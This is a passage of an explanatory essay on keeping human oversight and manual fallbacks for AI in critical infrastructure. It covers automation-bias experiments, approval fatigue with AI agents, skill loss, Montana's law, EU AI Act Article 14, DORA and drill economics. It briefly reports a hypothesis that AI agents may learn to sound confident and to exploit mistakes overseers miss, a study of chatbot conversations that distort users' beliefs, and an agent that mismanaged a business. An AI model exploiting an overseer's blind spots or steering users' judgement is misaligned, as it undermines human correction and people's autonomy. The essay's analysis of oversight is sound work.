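The participants failed as a safeguard because they rejected discriminatory advice no more often than fair advice, and they brought biases of their own. Automation bias alone doesn't explain this, because they rejected nearly half of the advice. An earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) even said they "largely ignored" it.

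A reviewer who sees one case at a time would struggle to detect bias. Suppose an AI picks the man in 60 per cent of choices between an equally good man and woman. In ten choices it would typically favour six men, but a fair AI would favour six or more about 38 per cent of the time by chance. In 1,000 choices it would favour about 600 men, which a fair AI would practically never do. An auditor who examines many decisions together can therefore find a bias that a conscientious manager can't, so the law shouldn't rely on the manager alone to find it.

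People deferred much more in a University of Washington experiment. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and details such as names signalled their race. Without AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI's advice was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026). Participants had little reason to overrule the AI because the qualified candidates were equally good. They might have resisted more if it had favoured someone plainly worse.

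Recommendations can also change people's judgement without reducing their accuracy. Suppose 50 of 100 benefit claims are false. One official flags 35 false claims and 5 honest ones, and another flags 45 false claims and 15 honest ones. Both judge 80 claims correctly, but the second accuses three times as many honest people. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who got recommendations were more inclined to say yes than people who got none, even though the two groups performed equally well. An agency that measured only its officials' accuracy would not detect such a shift.

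Evidence on whether explanations help people judge automated advice is mixed. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. By contrast, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that people made fairer parole decisions when they got explanations specifically about fairness. The researchers wrote the advice and explanations to control the amount of bias, and they acknowledge that results with a real AI system could differ.

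### When the person and the AI do better together

People do sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes. The same magazine article mentions child welfare workers who corrected wrong advice. But a supervisor who corrects some mistakes may also overrule the algorithm when it is right.

A judge who can overrule an AI's yes-or-no decisions improves on the AI's accuracy only if more than half of the judge's interventions are corrections. Suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 decisions right and the judge working alone gets 80. If the judge overrules the AI 12 times, correcting 7 errors and introducing 5, together they get 92 right, more than either gets alone. If the judge overrules it 20 times, correcting the same 7 errors but introducing 13, they get only 84.

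People who supervise an algorithm often fail to improve on its results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it, but worse than the algorithm alone. It also cites a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently by using extra information well. A court might therefore benefit from letting judges overrule an algorithm if it tracked which judges' interventions helped.

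Of the studies here, the 44 colonoscopy trials come closest to a clear success for a person and an AI working together. They compared doctors who used AI with doctors who didn't. They couldn't also test the AI alone, because software that marks growths on a screen can't steer a camera through a bowel.

### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

An AI agent can ask for a person's approval dozens of times a day. In their August 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that this work weakens the abilities it requires. People who use an agent have to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's plans, tools and results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. They get tired of approving requests and stop reading closely. Because they no longer do the underlying task, they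 gradually lose the knowledge they would need to spot a mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions, so if tired supervisors approve any plan that sounds confident, training may teach agents to sound confident. Agents might even learn which mistakes people rarely notice.

There is a fair amount of evidence for approval fatigue and over-reliance, but much of the evidence on skill loss comes from older kinds of automation or from people's own accounts of using AI, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. Critics could say that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a page to judge, whereas an agent requires them to authorise actions while keeping track of a plan with many steps. That difference is real, but people might still adapt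 by approving fewer actions and setting firmer limits in advance, as brokers do with automated trading.

Some of their proposed remedies change how a person reviews an agent's work:

- People write down their own decision before they see the AI's.
- The agent can do routine things alone, so that people have attention left for the important decisions.
- Managers plant known errors in the agent's output and check whether reviewers find them.
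- Companies stop rewarding reviewers for speed, and don't let people approve work they benefit from.

Other measures, such as enforced breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, are meant to preserve people's attention and skill over time. Mitchell and colleagues don't test any of these, and they admit that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. Monitoring reviewers can also turn into workplace surveillance. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators stop trusting it. Planted errors may avoid that problem if managers reveal them straight afterwards, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

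Some evidence suggests that people like being given less to decide. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the AI might distort someone's beliefs, make value judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe risks appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, mostly on personal subjects such as relationships. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks higher than average, which fits the worry about training on approval.

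However, *Who's in Charge?* is about individuals and doesn't measure whether an institution such as a hospital or a grid company can work without Claude. Sharma and colleagues also point out that losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. A sailor who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still gets to the right port as long as the GPS works.

### From one person's skill to an institution's capacity

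A navy needs enough sailors on each ship who can navigate by the stars, but not every sailor has to learn. The US Naval Academy had dropped celestial navigation but began teaching it again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. An institution can therefore recover a skill that most of its members have lost, if it still has people who can teach it and starts before an emergency.

An institution can also lose its capacity while everyone in it remains skilled. Suppose a warehouse has 40 planners who can together route 200 lorries an hour by hand, or five each. If AI makes them all a fifth slower at manual work, about the size of the fall in Poland, they can still route 160. If the company instead keeps only ten planners, with their skills intact, they can route 50. The redundancies would reduce capacity far more than the loss of skill, and no experiment on individuals would detect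 that reduction. NATS could process few flight plans by hand mainly because it had too few trained people and terminals. At the software company where staff reviewed a shrinking share of AI-written code, reviewers were short of time.

A company could keep a shared reserve of specialists instead of training everyone. This works for local faults but does little for common-mode failures, in which software used at every site fails everywhere at once. If ten such warehouses share a team of 20 people who plan by hand every week, the team can route 100 lorries an hour, which is half of one warehouse's normal traffic but only 5 per cent of the traffic at all ten.

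Drills have the longest record. Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, which shows that an industry can pay for practice for decades if regulators insist. Even so, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had not practised flying by hand at cruising altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. Simulators cannot include faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She also suggested letting operators run the real plant by hand briefly in each shift. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice from real faults.

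The evidence for rotation is less encouraging. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without it, so they were already alternating between aided and unaided work. If AI caused the fall in detection, this practice didn't prevent it. Practice without feedback may not be enough, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Rotation might work better where mistakes show up quickly, as when an operator misadjusts a valve and soon sees the level in a column move off target.

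A plant manager can't learn from these studies whether to switch the AI off once a week or once a year. An operator with many similar sites could find out by randomly assigning them to practise without AI every month, every three months or not at all. After a year, the operator could switch off the AI at each site for a day without warning, with a safe way to switch it back on, to see which schedule had best preserved the sites' ability to run without it.

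## Laws and guidance that require a way back to human control

As in the adoption game, competition discourages firms from paying for regular drills voluntarily. In 2025 Montana lawmakers considered a bill that would have made operators of AI-controlled infrastructure test a fallback every year, but the law they passed requires much less.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was meant mainly to protect people's right to own and use computers. State and local governments in Montana may now restrict lawful private computing only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, which is very hard for a government to prove. Both the final act and the original version, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), included a section on AI that wholly or partly controls critical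 infrastructure.

| | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any machine-learning system that controls a facility | Only systems that make "a consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one |
| Return to human control | Operator must be able to disable the AI's control within a reasonable time | No such duty |
| Effects of a shutdown | Operator must consider the disruption | No such duty |
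| Running without the AI | Operator must have a fallback and test its plan every year | No such duty |
| Paperwork | Risk management policy that includes the fallback | Risk management policy, written after the AI is in use |

The original bill dealt with two of the five conditions for practical governability, which were working means of control and the ability to withstand the effects of stopping. Under the Act, an operator's policy only has to be reasonable and take account of a recognised standard, such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan written to meet federal requirements also counts. Neither the bill nor the Act set a penalty or named an inspector.

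Operators can write the policy after they deploy the AI, which matters because manual controls cost least to keep before anyone removes them. If a company has already bought a boiler too small for manual operation, even an excellent policy will not let it run its plant at full output without AI.

The law applies to 22 kinds of facility, including power plants, water systems and telephone networks, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). But it doesn't define "consequential decision". In Colorado's 2024 AI law, the phrase meant decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. If Montana's courts read it that way, its law might not cover a program that adjusts valves at a waterworks.

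The Act also exempts AI used for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, along with cybersecurity, database and networking software. It also exempts technology that gives information or recommendations in ordinary language, provided its acceptable use policy bans unlawful content. A chatbot that advised a power station's control room would probably be exempt, even if the staff relied on it heavily. Both versions cover only machine learning, so neither would have applied to rule-based programs like those that failed at NATS and AWS.

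The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI and return a facility to human control as an example of a compelling public interest. The Act replaced that example with writing a risk management policy, a less obvious change that may matter more. A city that wanted to require a manual fallback could still argue that the requirement served a compelling interest, since the list is only illustrative, but it could no longer cite that example. State lawmakers could amend the Act at any time.

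Neither the Act nor MultiState's report of the change explains why the legislature dropped the shutdown duty. The sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, told Pluribus News that most states were going in the wrong direction on AI "because of fear-mongering" and were being unfair to business. Those views are consistent with dropping the duty, but he had also sponsored the version that included it.

When Montana's governor signed the Act in April 2025, similar measures in other states had little to do with fallbacks. Arizona had just stopped local governments from restricting the computing power people use at home. New Hampshire was considering adding a right to compute to its constitution, but MultiState reported that the proposal had less support. A New York bill took the opposite approach and would have banned state agencies from using automated decision systems in areas such as public assistance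 without continuing, meaningful human review.

### What counts as high-risk in the EU

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, in infrastructure these are AI safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. They are classed as high-risk because a failure could endanger many people and disrupt ordinary life, according to *Recital 55* of the Act. Food distribution isn't on the list, so the supermarket chain's warehouse software would fall outside this category.

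The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that, under draft guidelines, a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. Systems that only inform people or improve efficiency don't count. These examples come from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the safety component category a "narrow gateway".

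| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicts the load on a computer network |
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Analyses traffic flow without changing anything |
| Measures pressure in a drinking-water system | Predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability or shutdown | Forecasts electricity demand, or warns a control room of a likely outage |

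The Commission also leaves out an AI system that forecasts imbalances on the grid every 15 minutes. It accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead companies and affect the electricity supply, but sees no direct link between the system and that harm. California's AI agents for reviewing maintenance requests might well fall outside the category too if a European grid operator used them.

These examples depend on whether a failure could directly cause physical harm, and hardly at all on whether people could manage without the AI. *Recital 55* describes a safety component as something the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Read literally, this means that the more a waterworks depends on an AI controller to run, the weaker the case for calling the controller a safety component. The traffic-light example conflicts with this reading, because those lights are part of how the road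 works. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the original deadline of 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the category that includes infrastructure, a delay of 16 months. Duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028. The Act generally exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless someone significantly changes their design. An AI controller installed in 2026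 could therefore run for years without having to meet the duties.

### Article 14 and the five conditions

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what those people must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate.

| Condition | What Article 14 requires |
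|---|---|
| Seeing | People can monitor the system and detect anomalies |
| Understanding | People can grasp its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias |
| Time | Nothing specific |
| Means that work | People can override the system, or stop it in a safe state |
| Bearing the cost of stopping | Nothing |

The rules don't require enough time for a person to react, but a court might fill that gap by deciding that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" without it. The rules also don't address the disruption caused when a system stops, and that gap is harder to fill. In August 2023, NATS kept every aircraft safe but still left passengers stranded. Similarly, a water company could have a working stop button for its AI but nobody who could run the pumps afterwards.

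Other parts of the Act fill only some of this gap. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not require enough people to take over the AI's work. Under Article 15, a robust system "may" include backup plans but does not have to. Article 14 sets a fixed staffing number only for AI that identifies people by their faces or other physical features. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

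Making reviewers aware of automation bias doesn't necessarily make them good at catching errors, as the experiments on biased advice showed. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it.

The Act fits AI agents even less well. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that it assumes a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once in use, whereas an agent can plan and adapt over many steps. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Their opening example is a vending machine that Anthropic let Claude run. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who asked, and a later version at the *Wall Street Journal* gave away a games console and ordered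 live fish. A person who can overrule each transaction, such as the fish order, may still not notice that the business is steadily losing money.

### Exit plans for banks

European financial law deals much more directly with the difficulty of withdrawing a system. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It covers computer services in general, including both AI and rule-based software.

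Under DORA, a firm that buys a service supporting a critical or important function must have a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its own business or harming its customers. The firm must identify alternatives and work out how to move its data and services to another supplier or back in-house. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

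Testing can show whether the transition period is too short. Suppose a bank's contract for AI fraud checks gives it six months to leave, but a trial shows that moving to another supplier would take nine. Without the trial, the bank would have had three months with no fraud checks. Now it can negotiate a longer period before it needs one. If the service costs €200,000 a month and the bank pays both suppliers throughout the move, leaving would cost at least €1.8 million. The bank can include that figure when deciding whether to buy the service at all.

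An exit plan mainly helps a bank leave a supplier in an orderly way and does little if the supplier fails suddenly. DORA therefore also requires firms to test their business continuity plans at least once a year.

DORA also lets European supervisors oversee suppliers that many financial firms depend on. In November 2025 they named the first 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer. Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend or stop using a critical supplier. The usefulness of that power depends on the firms' exit plans, because an authority would be unlikely to order banks to leave a supplier if many of them couldn't keep payments running without it.

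A plan that works for one bank might fail if many banks use it at once. If ten banks that use one cloud company all plan to move to the same competitor, that competitor may not have room for them all in the same month. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires each firm to consider how much it depends on a few suppliers, but only a supervisor who reads all ten plans can see that they conflict.

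### Guidance for physical plants

Operational technology means the systems that run physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations. The most detailed advice on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) wrote with seven partners. NSA (2025) announced its release on 3 December 2025.

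The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They advise operators to plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and to limit how far it controls equipment without a person involved. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. They also warn that staff may lose the skills to work manually, and suggest training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the sound of a machine. They say contracts should let the operator disable AI features, and operators should ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to its maker.

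They also recommend thresholds at which a plant automatically stops using AI. Choosing one involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. Suppose a program checks a pump's AI controller every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and 2 per cent of readings break the limit by chance. If one bad reading is enough to switch to the conventional controller, the plant will do so about six times a day for no reason. If the program waits for three bad readings in a row, false alarms fall to

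288 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0023 a day,

or roughly one every 14 months. But the plant now takes ten minutes longer to respond to a real fault, which might be too long for a tank that is about to overflow. Chance errors also tend to come in clusters, so false alarms would probably be more frequent than this.

This guidance deals with all five conditions to some extent, which neither Montana's Act nor Article 14 does. It doesn't specify how much of a plant's normal service staff should be able to provide by hand, or how often they should practise. It is also voluntary, so the adoption game still applies.

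In *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that governments and companies should act soon. They compare AI to the internet connections that utilities began adding in the 1990s, which exposed them to hacking that they still struggle to prevent. As AI gradually replaces staff, they argue, people will have fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. They propose that AI in infrastructure follow established practices for safely introducing new technology, before changes become too expensive, and they think investment in AI is strong enough to cover the extra cost. The comparison with the internet partly supports their urgency, since utilities have spent decades adding security to equipment designed without it, but it also shows that late repairs are possible, if expensive.

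### Is a fallback worth the money?

Companies can reasonably object that a fallback costs money every year and may never be needed. Suppose an AI failure at a water company would cost the public £50 million and happens once in ten years. A reserve of trained staff that could keep half the service going would save £25 million per failure, or an average of £2.5 million a year. The public gains if the reserve costs less than that. But if the company bears only 2 per cent of the loss, about the share NATS expected to pay, the reserve saves it £50,000 a year. If the reserve costs between £50,000 and £2.5 million a year, the public would benefit from it, but a sensible company won't pay for it unless the law requires it to.

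The same calculation counts against requiring a full fallback everywhere. At NATS, the panel agreed that 200 extra staff weren't worth their cost. A law could instead require a fallback that maintains only essential services at first, such as enough water for homes and hospitals but not for car washes.

A company can also object that foreign rivals won't have to pay. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, replies that countries will compete on AI for a long time and will have repeated accidents. A country that recovers quickly could therefore overtake one that developed AI faster but lost more to accidents, and even small advantages could accumulate. This is plausible, but if serious accidents are very rare, a reckless country could stay ahead for decades.

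### When drills cause outages

Switching off AI can interrupt a service, which is presumably why Montana's original bill required operators to consider the disruption. Practising has risks too. The Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of its emergency power, after operators had disabled safety systems.

Not practising also carries a risk, because a fallback can stop working without anyone noticing. Someone might disconnect a cable, or the last person who knew the procedure might retire. If this happens once every five years, and a test always reveals it, then on average the problem goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests:

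share of time without a working fallback ≈ 0.2 a year × interval in years ÷ 2.

The plant has no working fallback 10 per cent of the time if the fallback is tested yearly, and under 1 per cent of the time if it is tested monthly.

To find the best interval between drills, suppose the AI has a 10 per cent chance of failing each year and each drill has a 1 in 500 chance of causing an outage.

| Drills | Outage because AI and fallback both fail | Outage caused by a drill | Total chance a year |
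|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Twice a year | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Every month | 0.1% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

If an outage during a drill does as much damage as an unplanned one, two drills a year are best here, and monthly drills do more harm than good. But an outage during a drill should be much shorter, because staff are ready and can usually switch the AI back on. If it does a tenth of the damage, monthly drills become the best of the three options.

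Operators can reduce the risk further by practising at one site at a time, when demand is low, and by agreeing in advance when to stop. The yearly test in Montana's original bill therefore looks like a reasonable minimum, and regulators could require more frequent tests at plants where drills are safe.

### Making sure the fallback exists

A company can formally comply with a fallback rule and still have no fallback, much as Knight Capital had a certificate but no working limit on its router.

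A drill is harder to fake than a document because it produces a result that an inspector can check. A regulator might require a waterworks to supply 60 per cent of normal demand for 24 hours without its AI, starting within 30 minutes. Lawyers could argue for years about whether a company had met a vaguer requirement, such as returning to human control within "a reasonable amount of time". American hospitals already have to carry out a similar drill, running their emergency generators for at least half an hour every month.

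Companies could still cheat by bringing in retired operators for the day. Inspectors can make that difficult by choosing the date themselves, giving little notice and checking who normally works the shift.

Automatic limits set in advance, such as stock exchange circuit breakers, don't depend on staff keeping up their skills. An inspector can test one in minutes by feeding a simulated fault to a copy of the system. But a waterworks still needs a fallback after the limit trips.

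The officials running Robodebt were unwilling to switch it off, so neither drills nor limits would have stopped it. When the people in charge won't stop a system, somebody outside the organisation needs the power to order a stop, as financial authorities have under DORA.
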